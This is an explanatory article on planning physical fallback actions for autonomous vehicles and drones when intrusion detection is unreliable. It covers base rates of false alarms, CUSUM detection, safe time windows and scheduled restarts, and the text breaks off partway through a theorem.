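# Planning physical fallback actions for autonomous systems whose intrusion detection is unreliable

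## Why plan a physical fallback when the detector may be wrong

An autonomous system, such as a driverless taxi, delivery drone, crewless ship or automated factory machine, senses its surroundings, chooses its own movements and carries them out. These systems run on networked software, so people can break into them. Because they move heavy objects near people, a break-in can injure someone. A physical fallback is a movement that engineers plan in advance for a break-in, such as slowing down, pulling over, stopping or landing. It is hard to know when to use the fallback because the software that detects break-ins misses some attacks and raises false alarms.

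Most of the vocabulary comes from road vehicles. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) divides a driverless vehicle's work into perception, planning and control. Perception turns data from cameras, radar, laser scanners and GPS into a picture of the road, planning picks a path through it, and control works the steering, throttle and brakes. An attacker who corrupts perception does not need to tamper with the brakes, because the planner will then choose a path that is sensible for a false picture of the road.

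### Intrusions and the software that looks for them

An intrusion is unauthorised influence over a machine's software, network messages or sensor readings. To reach the software, an attacker may start with a weakly defended computer, such as the one that runs the entertainment screen, and move from there to engine control. *REACT* (Hamad, Finkenzeller and colleagues, 2024) calls this a stepping-stone attack. Sensors can be attacked from outside the vehicle without changing any code. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2022) explains that sound waves can disturb a gyroscope and fake radio signals can mislead a GPS receiver.

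An intrusion detector is software that raises an alarm when messages, code or physical behaviour look like an intrusion. Many detectors score behaviour. In the notation of Tsai and colleagues, a function *f*(*s*, *M*) compares the current behaviour *s* with a stored model *M* of normal driving and returns a score between 0 and 1. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold *T*. With a lower *T*, it catches more attacks but also flags more unusual but harmless behaviour.

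Some intrusion detectors read network messages. The computers inside a car mostly communicate over the Controller Area Network (CAN) bus, a shared line with no built-in security, and every message on it carries an identifying number. Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026), in *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, tested FlowNGram, a detector that learns from clean traffic which short sequences of these numbers normally occur and flags any others. A flood of forged messages disrupts the usual order at once. A masquerade attack is harder to detect because the attacker silences the genuine sender and sends false data under the same number and at the same rate, so the traffic pattern hardly changes.

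Other detectors compare sensor readings with a physical model. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who fakes GPS signals so that a drone registers a greater height than its true one. The drone descends to correct the supposed error and eventually lands where the attacker wants it. A physical model can predict the height that the drone's control actions should produce, and a mismatch with the GPS reading reveals the attack. But if the model doesn't account for wind, a gust can cause a false alarm. *UAV-SEAD* (2026), which presents a dataset of drone anomalies, reports that such methods often struggle on small drones, whose models are incomplete and leave out disturbances.

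### Four outcomes for a moving machine

The running example is an invented fleet of 500 driverless shuttles, and all its numbers are illustrative. Each shuttle drives 12 hours a day on city streets at up to 15 metres per second (54 km/h), so the fleet totals 6,000 vehicle-hours a day, or about 2.2 million a year.

At any moment either someone is intruding on a given shuttle or nobody is, and the detector either raises an alarm or stays silent.

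| Outcome | Intrusion | Alarm | What it means for a shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alarm | Yes | Yes | A response can still prevent harm, provided it works on a machine that an attacker partly controls |
| False alarm | No | Yes | A healthy shuttle slows or stops for nothing, and its passengers and the traffic behind it bear the risk |
| Missed intrusion | Yes | None in time | The attacker keeps control, and only limits already in force protect anyone |
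| Correct silence | No | No | The shuttle drives on |

A shuttle at top speed covers 30 metres in two seconds, so an accurate alarm that comes two seconds late may be useless, in which case it counts as a missed intrusion. Attackers can lengthen the delay by working gradually. Dash and colleagues describe stealthy attacks that feed in small errors, each too slight to trigger the detector, until the vehicle has drifted well off course.

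Nobody in the control room can tell which row of the table applies, because a false alarm looks the same as a correct one when it arrives, and a missed intrusion looks the same as correct silence. The operator therefore has to choose how to respond to alarms in general, and how much protection to keep when there is no alarm, without knowing whether the detector is right.

### Why a stop is not safe by definition

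A fallback action is any physical response that engineers prepare in advance, from a speed cap to a full stop. A halt is a fallback action that ends the machine's movement or its service. The minimal-risk condition is the stable state that a fallback aims to reach, such as being parked on the shoulder. SAE J3016, the standard that supplies most automated-driving terms, describes it as "a stable, stopped condition", but the idea also applies beyond road vehicles. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its backup may be a safe circle that it can fly repeatedly.

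A minimal-risk condition is only the least risky one available in the current situation and need not be safe, as Kröger and Brettin (2026) stress in *Automated vehicles*. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) likewise distinguish a safe state, which poses no unreasonable risk, from a minimal-risk condition, which may still exceed the risk that society accepts. Several of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time and, on their assumptions, judged the manoeuvre unsafe. In their view, a vehicle that brakes without analysing its surroundings is not performing a minimal-risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to stop somewhere harmless.

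Official wording has begun to reflect this point. A May 2026 drafting proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table of the UN's automated-driving rules. Member countries have been able to object to a draft regulation on automated-driving systems since a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July.

### The argument for preparing a fallback

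A physical fallback is worth planning because no detector catches every attack. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) starts from this premise, and later measurements support it. Koltai and colleagues tested five detection methods on seven public datasets, training each method only on attack-free traffic. Their main measure, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of normal traffic correctly passed, so a detector that never raises an alarm scores 50%. One method, FlowNGram, scored 99.81% on recordings from a Volvo, the data used in its original evaluation, but 55.60% on the ROAD dataset and exactly 50% on a dataset from a Kia.

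Some of that collapse may have other causes. The Kia recordings have known inconsistencies in their attack labels, and the researchers deliberately avoided tuning the methods to each dataset. But an operator who buys a detector is in much the same position, because their vehicle differs from the developer's and they have no real attacks to tune the detector on.

Some physical harm, such as a shuttle running over a pedestrian, cannot be undone the way a corrupted database can be restored from a backup. For this reason, Abdi and colleagues separate cyber-security from physical safety and try to guarantee physical safety even after cyber-security has failed. Because of inertia, even an attacker with full control needs time to push a machine from a safe state into an unsafe one. Their method uses that time to restart the computer on a schedule, with or without an alarm.

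People cannot design a good response in the seconds after an alarm. Carmakers are setting up remote security centres where experts study attacks on their vehicles, but Hamad and colleagues report in *REACT* that the European Union's cybersecurity agency has cautioned that responding to a serious attack could take days or even weeks. Meanwhile, the vehicle must either drive on with a compromised part or do without a part it may need. Their prototype chooses a response on board in about 30 milliseconds on average, even with the slowest selection method they tried, because it picks from a list that people wrote beforehand.

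An incident without any attacker shows the same timing. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor radioed three times for a recovery. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, an automatic system, fitted to the fleet less than two years earlier, then rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. Nobody on the scene could have worked out and programmed that manoeuvre in the time available.

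A sufficiently capable AI might be able to improvise a fallback, but this would still take preparation. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues propose something close to improvisation, because existing recovery methods fail when nobody has loaded safe destinations before the mission, or when a destination turns out to be temporarily unsafe. In their plan, a language model uses the drone's camera feed to choose a landing site, picking an empty roof rather than a crowded one. Because the model might choose a place that is unsafe or out of reach, they also want a separate verifier to check its choice. Someone then has to prepare the verifier before take-off, instead of a list of landing sites.

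Research has so far focused more on detecting intrusions than on responding to them. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) observes that most work separates detection from vehicle control or offers only a few fixed responses.

### The worry about halting on suspicion

Halts cause harm too, and most alarms are false because real intrusions are rare. Koltai and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which even very precise detectors could produce many alerts. If the shuttle fleet's detector raised only one false alarm per 1,000 vehicle-hours, stopping at every alarm would halt six uncompromised shuttles a day, some of them in fast traffic or on level crossings.

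Ordinary computer security is a poor guide for vehicles because its usual remedy, killing the suspect program and restarting it, may itself cause an accident, according to Hamad, Tsantekidis and Prevelakis (2019) in *Red-Zone*. Many drones land when something fails, but Dash and colleagues note that a drone that lands in response to an alarm may come down on dangerous ground or in the attacker's hands. Sometimes the attacker wants the vehicle to stop, and if an operator halts the fleet at the faintest alarm, anyone who can trigger the detector can stop the fleet.

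Resuming driving after a fallback stop is a separate problem. Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 reasons for a minimal-risk manoeuvre, including cyberattacks, and found that current rules cover little of what happens afterwards. European rules require confirmation that the cause has gone before the vehicle leaves its stopping place. A remote operator may have to confirm this while watching several vehicles, with incomplete data from each. After a false alarm, the operator must establish that there was no intrusion, which can take longer than dealing with a flat tyre.

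A parked vehicle also stops providing any safety advantage it has over human drivers. In an interview reported by 林 (2026) in *無人計程車最大風險是駭客 專家：仍比人類開車安全*, the transport engineer Kara Kockelman calls hacking the greatest risk for driverless taxis, but estimates that with enough support they could be five or even ten times as safe as human drivers. Her figure is not a measurement, but if it is roughly right, a false alarm that sends passengers back to ordinary cars makes them less safe.

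These are reasons to have fallbacks other than a full stop, and to avoid stopping at every alarm, but not reasons to go without a fallback. It is harder to decide how strong a response a given amount of evidence justifies, and the common advice to be conservative does not settle this.

### Three meanings of "conservative"

*Red-Zone* calls for a vehicle to respond before an attack does damage, which can mean acting on weak evidence. It acknowledges that false alarms become more likely as the security limits tighten. For the shuttles, this approach would mean pulling over at the first odd message.

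It can also mean choosing the mildest sufficient action. Hobbs and colleagues ask a backup system to keep the machine safe while staying as close as possible to what the main controller intended. *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar approach in an autonomous racing car. The car's software checks sensor readings against predictions at two thresholds, one for degraded readings and one for critical ones, and a fault in only one of its two sources of absolute position does not by itself trigger an emergency intervention.

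In control theory, "conservative" usually describes a machine that always operates inside tighter limits than it needs, whether or not an alarm has been raised. A permanent speed cap of 10 metres per second would be conservative in this sense. If a shuttle brakes at an illustrative 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 17 metres to stop from that speed and 37.5 metres from 15 metres per second. The cap helps even when the detector misses an intrusion, provided the attacker cannot lift it, but it also slows trips when there is no attack.

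An operator who acts on weak evidence will mostly be acting on machines that haven't been compromised. This is tolerable if the action is gentle but dangerous if it is an emergency stop. However, a gentle action may leave a real attacker in control.

Dash and colleagues tested a recovery method that assumes the worst and ignores every sensor as soon as an alarm sounds. They attacked two of a drone's five sensors. Without sensor feedback, the drone climbed as high as 18 metres during take-off when its target was 10. During landing, it descended so hesitantly that it took about 20 seconds longer than planned and touched down 15 metres from its destination. They describe the first response as aggressive and the second as overly conservative, but both came from the same cautious assumption that no sensor could be trusted.

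## How far an intrusion alarm can be trusted

When an alarm goes off, the operator needs to know how likely it is that the intrusion is real. This depends on how often the detector catches intrusions and how often it raises false alarms, both of which its maker can test. It also depends on the base rate, which is the average number of intrusions per hour of operation. People tend to forget the base rate, which makes them trust alarms far too much when intrusions are rare.

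### Why most alarms are false

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains the fallacy with a medical test. The test gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. If 10,000 people take the test, the one who is sick will probably test positive, but so will about 100 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

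The same arithmetic applies to intrusions. If *I* stands for an intrusion and *A* for an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm is correct:

P(*I* | *A*) = P(*I*) × P(*A* | *I*) ÷ [P(*I*) × P(*A* | *I*) + P(not *I*) × P(*A* | not *I*)]

The numerator represents correct alarms and the denominator all alarms. When intrusions are rare, P(not *I*) is close to 1, so even a tiny chance of a false alarm, P(*A* | not *I*), can produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

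Axelsson calculated what share of alarms would be correct on a hypothetical office network that writes a million log entries a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in ten entries each, so one entry in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only one harmless entry in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are correct. If it catches 70% of intrusions, which Axelsson considered more realistic, the share falls to 58%. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms are correct, even with perfect detection.

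Axelsson knew of no experiments on how security staff cope with false intrusion alarms, but research in power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm at all by the time half its alerts are false.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, showed what a "low" false-alarm rate means in practice, using a large network that received 2.5 terabytes of data a day in 2011. A detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of data packets, a typical rate for detectors that look for unusual behaviour, would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour on that network. One analyst can examine about 12 alerts an hour, so the network would need almost 37,000 analysts on every shift. Erbacher estimated that false-alarm rates had fallen tenfold at best since Axelsson's paper, while the volume of data had grown by much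 more.

Erbacher's staffing figure assumes that an analyst looks at every flagged packet separately. Software that merged repeated alerts would reduce the figure, and Erbacher calls for research on this. But merging would have to remove nearly all the alerts to make the workload manageable.

### What one alarm means for the shuttle fleet

Suppose, for illustration, that intrusions on the shuttles occur once per million vehicle-hours. Suppose also that the detector checks each shuttle once a minute, has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm at each check, and catches 90% of intrusions.

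The fleet drives 6,000 hours a day, so the detector makes 360,000 checks and raises about 3.6 false alarms a day, or 1,314 a year. Each year the fleet drives 2.19 million hours and has about 2.2 intrusions, of which the detector catches about two. Only about two of roughly 1,316 alarms are therefore correct. After one alarm, the operator's belief (the probability of an intrusion given all the evidence so far) should be about 0.15%.

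Axelsson's detector had the same false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, yet most of its alarms were correct because the base rate was higher. An intrusion is about 1,200 times more likely per log entry in the office network than per shuttle check. The table shows how much the belief changes if the fleet's base rate is 100 times higher or lower with the same detector.

| Base rate (illustrative) | Intrusions a year | False alarms a year | Belief after one alarm |
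|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 million hours | 0.02 | 1,314 | 0.0015% |
| 1 per million hours | 2.2 | 1,314 | 0.15% |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 219 | 1,314 | 13% |

Even at the highest rate, about seven alarms in eight are false.

A detector that caught every intrusion would raise the belief in the middle row only from 0.15% to 0.17%, while cutting false alarms tenfold would raise it to about 1.5%. For an alarm to be as likely true as false, the chance of a false alarm would have to drop from 1 in 100,000 checks to about 1 in 67 million. This is why Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed intrusions do.

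The alarm multiplies the probability that an intrusion began in that particular minute by 90,000, but only from about 1 in 60 million to about 1 in 670, or 0.15%. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma for ordinary computer systems. Acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. Whether 1 in 670 justifies slowing a shuttle depends on the drawbacks of slowing and the harm it could prevent.

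Silence can be trusted much more than an alarm, mainly because intrusions are rare. A shuttle whose detector is silent is almost certainly free of intrusion, but this would be nearly as true if it had no detector. The detector in the example still misses about one intrusion every four and a half years.

### Why the base rate is uncertain

An operator cannot look up the base rate of intrusions for a new kind of vehicle. Suppose the shuttles complete their first year, 2.19 million hours, with no recorded intrusions. If the true rate were 1.4 per million hours, there would still be about a 5% chance of a year without intrusions. The operator can use this record to rule out very high rates, but not to distinguish one intrusion per million hours from one per 100 million. Some intrusions may also have gone unnoticed and so be missing from the record.

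The shuttles run the same software, so an attacker who finds one weakness may be able to use it on many of them at once. An attack on 50 shuttles every 23 years gives the same average as 2.2 separate intrusions a year, but the fleet's record would look excellent until the attack. A sudden cluster of alarms across the fleet is therefore stronger evidence of an intrusion than a single alarm, unless a storm or a faulty software update could have caused the cluster.

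The base rate can also jump, because attackers respond to new tools and opportunities. On 3 November 2026, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that officials could point to a surge in newly discovered software weaknesses, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that used them. Three weeks later the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but automated tools and cheap AI models made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. A base rate estimated from what experts had seen by early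 November was therefore already out of date.

The FBI then warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting several critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not name the government agencies the attackers had targeted.

These warnings concern organisations' computer systems, and none of them gives a rate per vehicle-hour. They are a reason to recalculate the belief for a range of base rates, and again when the threat changes. If the base rate for the shuttles rose tenfold, the belief after one alarm would rise from 0.15% to about 1.5%, with the same detector and alarm.

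Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the FBI also wants organisations to contain such attacks automatically. In an office, containment may mean disconnecting one computer. If it meant stopping a shuttle, more than 98 of every 100 automatic stops would be unnecessary, even at the higher belief of 1.5%.

### Adding up evidence over time

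Checking for intrusions once a minute keeps the arithmetic simple, but a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second travels 900 metres between checks. Checking ten times a second would detect an intrusion sooner, but at the same 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm per check, it would produce 2,160 false alarms a day. A better method is to read the sensors often and raise an alarm only when suspicious readings accumulate.

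The standard way to do this is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". Das and Ganguly (2026), in *OT-DETECT*, use it in a detector for physical systems such as water tanks and power grids. A model predicts each sensor reading, and the detector calculates the residual, which is the difference between the actual reading and the prediction. It then gives the residual a score *X*, the logarithm of how probable that residual is during an attack divided by how probable it is in normal running. A positive score points towards an attack and a negative one points away from it. The running total *S* starts at zero and follows this rule:

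*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *X*ₜ), with an alarm when *S*ₜ ≥ *h*

For example, scores of −0.4, +0.3, +0.9 and −1.5 give running totals of 0, 0.3, 1.2 and 0. The effect of one odd reading soon fades, but a series of them raises the total to the threshold *h*.

The total never goes below zero because a long quiet period would otherwise delay the next alarm. Suppose a shuttle takes ten readings a second, with an average score of −0.5 in normal driving and +0.5 during an attack. Without the floor at zero, an hour of normal driving would bring the total down to −18,000, and an attack would have to last an hour to bring it back to zero. With the floor, the total is near zero when the attack begins and reaches a threshold of 5 after about ten readings, or one second, and a threshold of 10 after about two seconds.

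The higher threshold costs the shuttle an extra second, or 15 metres at top speed, but harmless disturbances are less likely to reach it. Das and Ganguly prove limits on both effects. Over a fixed number of readings, the probability of a false alarm is at most

2 × exp(−*h*² ÷ 8*V*)

where *V* increases with the number of readings and the noisiness of the scores. The average delay after an attack begins is at most

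⌈*θh* ÷ *c*⌉ + 1 ÷ (exp(*c*) − 1)

where the brackets mean rounding up, *θ* is a positive constant and *c* is larger when the attack stands out more clearly from normal readings.

The false-alarm limit falls quickly as *h* rises. Doubling the threshold can cut it from 27% to 0.07%, while the main part of the delay limit only doubles. This tradeoff is worthwhile when attacks stand out clearly, but when *c* is small, even a modest threshold can mean a long delay. The guarantee against false alarms also weakens over longer periods. If the noise stays the same, the operator would have to double *h* to keep the same guarantee for a drive four times as long.

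Das and Ganguly also simulated four connected water tanks 150 times at each of several settings. The table gives their results for a weak attack and for one whose random disturbances had five times the variance.

| Threshold *h* | Weak attack: runs with a false alarm | Weak attack: average delay | Strong attack: runs with a false alarm | Strong attack: average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 46 steps | 10% | 2.3 steps |
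| 50 | 0% | 279 steps | 0% | 7.9 steps |
| 80 | 0% | 521 steps | 0% | 11 steps |

Raising the threshold from 10 to 50 removed the false alarms in both cases. It added fewer than six steps to the detection delay for the strong attack, but more than 230 for the weak one. The absence of false alarms is limited evidence, because a detector with a 2% chance of a false alarm per run would still have about a 5% chance of producing none in 150 runs. Using the detector in a fleet that makes 360,000 checks a day would require evidence about much rarer false alarms.

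### How long detection takes on a real machine

Detection delay is the time from the start of an intrusion to the alarm. Guo, Kim and colleagues measured it in *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017), using a small two-wheeled robot that drove across a 3 by 4 metre room. The robot had a wheel sensor, a laser scanner and an indoor positioning system, and the detector compared the sensor readings with a physical model's predictions. The team tried 11 attack scenarios, including false position signals, a blocked laser scanner, malicious code in the wheel controller and a jammed wheel.

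The detector identified the attack in all 11 cases. On average, alarms came 0.35 seconds after an attack on a sensor and 0.61 seconds after an attack on the wheels. Individual delays ranged from 0.23 seconds for a disconnected laser scanner to 0.76 seconds for a jammed wheel.

Most of this delay was deliberate. The test result usually crossed its limit at the first reading after an attack began, but the researchers did not want a bump in the floor to set off the alarm, so they required two suspicious readings in a row for a sensor attack and three out of six for an attack on the wheels. This is a simpler version of the trade-off in CUSUM, where a longer wait brings fewer false alarms.

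The robot moved at about 0.05 metres per second, so it travelled two or three centimetres before the alarm. A shuttle at 15 metres per second would travel about 5 metres in 0.35 seconds and 9 metres in 0.61 seconds. Guo and colleagues expect shorter delays on faster machines, whose controllers run more cycles per second. But a city street has more bumps, gusts and reflections than a laboratory floor, so an operator may have to require a larger number of suspicious readings before each alarm, which would lengthen the delay.

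### Attacks that look like noise

Every sensor is a little inaccurate, and every machine drifts slightly from its predicted path, so a detector has to tolerate small deviations or it would raise false alarms constantly. An attacker can avoid detection by keeping changes within that tolerance, as in the gradual drift attacks that Dash and colleagues describe.

Such an attack produces CUSUM scores that are still negative on average, so the total keeps falling back to zero, and any alarm comes late and largely by chance. Lowering *h* does not solve the problem, because ordinary noise would then cross the threshold too. If readings during an attack follow exactly the same pattern as normal readings, a detector that looks only at those readings cannot tell the two apart at any threshold.

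Das and Ganguly's mathematical guarantees allow for some uncertainty about what normal and attacked readings look like, but hold only if the two ranges of possibilities do not overlap. When they allowed so much uncertainty that the ranges overlapped, their detector raised few false alarms but took an extremely long time to find attacks. Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025), in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, prove that their detector rarely misses an attack, but only for attacks above a certain minimum strength. Their attacker may lie dormant for a long time before acting, and knows how the system works and which detection method it uses, so they do not rely on keeping the detector's design secret.

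Some detectors keep learning what is normal while they operate. Axelsson notes that an attacker may be able to teach such a detector to treat the intrusion as normal.

An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to accept limits. On the robot, Guo and colleagues found that a false shift in position had to stay under 2 centimetres and a change in speed under 0.006 metres per second. They concluded that attacks this small could not do significant harm, because the robot's controller keeps correcting its path and the errors do not build up. That is plausible for their robot, but 0.006 metres per second was about 13% of its speed, and the same proportion would be almost 2 metres per second on a shuttle at top speed. The harm a hidden attacker can do within such limits depends on how the machine moves.

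### Why laboratory scores overstate performance

Test data usually contain far more attacks than real life. Erbacher cites one test set in which 40% of the samples were attacks. If the shuttle detector, with its 90% detection rate and 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, ran on a test set with that mix, more than 99.99% of its alarms would be correct. On the street, only 0.15% of its alarms would be correct, because attacks are much rarer there.

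Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is just as misleading. Erbacher objects that it gives harmless traffic the same weight as attacks, although there is vastly more harmless traffic. On the illustrative numbers, the shuttle detector is right in about 99.999% of checks. A detector that never raised an alarm would miss every attack but score higher, at 99.999998%.

Balanced accuracy, the measure that Koltai and colleagues used for car networks, does not reward silence in this way, but it is insensitive to changes in false alarms at the rates that matter to a fleet. The shuttle detector scores just under 95%. If its false-alarm chance rose a hundredfold, to 1 in 1,000 checks, its score would fall by only about 0.05 percentage points, but the operator would get 360 false alarms a day instead of 3.6.

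The meaning of a reported "false alarm rate" needs checking. Erbacher found researchers using the term for the share of harmless samples that a detector flags, the share of alarms that are false, and the share of attacks that a detector misses. For the shuttle detector, these would be 0.001%, 99.85% and 10%, respectively. Erbacher also found a survey that compared false alarm rates from several papers, although the papers had calculated them differently.

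Tuning adds to the gap, because Guo and colleagues chose their detector's settings using the same 20 experiments on which they reported average error rates below 1%. New conditions would probably produce more errors. Even their average false positive rate of 0.86% would mean about 3,100 false alarms a day at the shuttles' 360,000 daily checks. The comparison is somewhat unfair because many of the robot's errors occurred just as an attack started or stopped, but it shows that a good laboratory result can fall far short of what a fleet needs.

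In the OT-DETECT simulations, the detector's usefulness depended on a single smoothing setting. With a threshold of 10 and a weak attack, the lowest setting caused a false alarm in every run, while the highest led to an average delay of 742 steps. Das and Ganguly's method also needs examples of attacked readings for training. They suggest getting these from controlled experiments or past records, but a new fleet has no record of past attacks, and the experiments may not include the kind of attack that comes next.

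An operator can measure a detector's false-alarm rate directly before relying on it. The shuttle fleet could run the detector for a month without connecting it to the brakes and would collect about 108 alarms, nearly all of them false. That is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate to within about 20% for the streets and weather the shuttles drive in.

The detection rate is harder to establish because real intrusions are too rare to count, so the operator has to stage attacks. If the detector caught 90 out of 100 staged attacks, its true detection rate for attacks of that kind would probably lie between about 82% and 95%. This uncertainty barely changes the estimated probability of an intrusion after an alarm, which would stay between 0.14% and 0.16%, but it affects how much protection the shuttles need when there is no alarm.

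Staged attacks of different strengths also show how widely detection delays vary. The operator should plan for slow detections as well as the average one, because a shuttle that is usually safe when the alarm takes half a second can still hit someone when the alarm takes three seconds.

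## How long the machine stays safe once an attacker is in control

A machine's inertia sets its safe window, which is the longest time an attacker can have full control and still leave the machine recoverable. Whether an alarm arrives in time depends on this window. Engineers can calculate the window before the machine enters service, without knowing how often attacks occur or how good the detector is.

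### Safe, reachable and recoverable states

The calculation starts from the machine's state, the numbers that describe its position and motion at one moment. For a shuttle drifting sideways in its lane, two numbers are enough: the distance *d* to the nearest obstacle beside it and its sideways speed *v* towards that obstacle.

The safe set, *S*, contains every state that breaks no safety rule. For the shuttle, these are the states in which *d* is greater than zero.

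The reachable set contains every state the machine could be in after a given time, from a given starting state and under a given controller. Engineers don't know what an attacker will do, so they calculate this set allowing for every command that the motors, brakes and steering can carry out.

The recoverable set, *R*, contains the states from which the safety controller, a simple trusted controller that can take over from the main one, can still prevent harm. It is smaller than the safe set. For example, a shuttle moving sideways at 1.5 metres per second towards a parked car 0.2 metres away has not hit anything yet. But if the safety controller can reduce that speed by at most 2 metres per second every second, the shuttle needs 0.56 metres to stop, so a collision is already unavoidable. The shuttle is recoverable only when *v*² ÷ 2*b* is less than *d*, where *v* is its sideways speed towards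 the car, *b* is the strongest sideways deceleration available and *d* is its distance from the car.

The safe window is then the longest time *t* for which the machine cannot leave *S* before *t* and must still be in *R* at *t*, whatever the attacker does. A response to an alarm works if it fits this time budget:

detection delay + switching time ≤ safe window

Switching time runs from the alarm until the safety controller's commands take effect.

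### The time budget for a shuttle

Suppose a shuttle is driving straight, with 1 metre between its side and a row of parked cars. Neither an attacker nor the safety controller can accelerate it sideways at more than 2 metres per second squared. If an attacker steers towards the cars as hard as possible, the shuttle moves ½ × 2 × *t*² = *t*² metres sideways in *t* seconds, so it reaches the cars after 1 second.

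The safe window is shorter than that, because after *t* seconds the shuttle also has a sideways speed of 2*t*. The safety controller needs another *t*² metres to cancel this speed. The two distances add up to 2*t*², which must stay within 1 metre, so the safety controller has to take over within about 0.71 seconds. For a margin *m*, an attacker's acceleration *a* and a safety controller's deceleration *b*, the window is

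√(2*m* ÷ [*a* × (1 + *a* ÷ *b*)])

If the safety controller could steer only half as hard as the attacker, the window would shrink to 0.58 seconds.

If switching takes 0.2 seconds, the detector has about 0.51 seconds to raise the alarm. On Guo and colleagues' robot, the average detection delay was 0.35 seconds for sensor attacks and 0.61 seconds for wheel attacks. With a 0.35-second delay, the shuttle's safety controller takes over after 0.55 seconds and stops the drift with about 0.4 metres to spare. With a 0.61-second delay, it takes over after 0.81 seconds, when the shuttle is 0.34 metres from the parked cars. The shuttle needs 0.66 metres to stop drifting, so it hits them.

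The window also depends on how the shuttle is moving when the attack begins. If it is already drifting towards the cars at 0.5 metres per second, perhaps while steering around a pothole, the window falls to 0.48 seconds and even the faster response fails. An operator therefore has to plan for the shortest window that occurs in ordinary driving, or recalculate the window continuously.

To budget for slow detections too, an operator can use a second limit from Das and Ganguly, a delay that their detector exceeds with a probability of at most *δ*:

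⌈(*θh* + log(1 ÷ *δ*)) ÷ *c*⌉ readings

The other symbols mean the same as in the limit on the average delay, with *h* as the alarm threshold. Suppose that *θ* and *c* are both 1 and the operator accepts a 1% chance of a late alarm. At ten readings a second, the shuttle's 0.51 seconds allow only five readings, so *h* can be at most 0.4, which is low enough that a single odd reading could easily set off the detector. At 50 readings a second, there is time for 25 readings, and *h* can rise to about 20 if each reading still adds as much new information.

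The safe window therefore limits how far an operator can raise the threshold to avoid false alarms. When an attack closely resembles normal driving, *c* is small, and there may be no threshold that keeps both false alarms and late alarms acceptably rare.

### Restarting without waiting for an alarm

When the detector is too slow for the budget, or may miss the attack altogether, protection has to work without an alarm. The scheduled restarts of Abdi and colleagues cut off any attacker's control before the safe window runs out. Each cycle has five steps:

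1. The computer reboots and loads its software from memory that nobody can change while the machine is running. This removes anything malicious from the running system.
2. The network and debugging connections stay off for a short isolated interval, so nobody can break in. The sensors and actuators (the motors and other parts that produce movement) stay connected, and the safety controller keeps the machine steady.
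3. Meanwhile, another program calculates how long the machine could run under an attacker's control before the next restart. It tries one time, then a longer one if the first passes the safety conditions or a shorter one if it fails.
4. The program sends the answer to a separate hardware timer, which accepts only one setting per restart. Software on the main computer cannot change or cancel it afterwards.
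5. The connections reopen and the main controller runs until the timer forces the next reboot.

If the machine is too close to danger, no restart time meets the conditions, so the isolated interval continues until the safety controller has moved the machine far enough away.

The conditions come from a theorem. Let *x* be the current state, *δ* the time until the next restart begins, *T*ᵣ the time a reboot takes, and *T*ₐ the time the safety controller has to steady the machine afterwards. Reach(*x*, *C*, ≤ *T*) means all the states that the machine could pass through within time *T* under controller *C*, and Reach(*x*, *C*, = *T*) means those it could be in at exactly that time. UC is the untrusted controller, which an attacker may be running, and SC is the safety controller. If *Y* stands for Reach(*x*, UC, = *δ* + *T*ᵣ), the states possible when the reboot ends, the conditions are:

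1. Reach(*x*, UC, ≤ *δ* + *T*ᵣ) ⊆ *S*. Whatever the attacker does, the machine stays safe until the reboot is complete.
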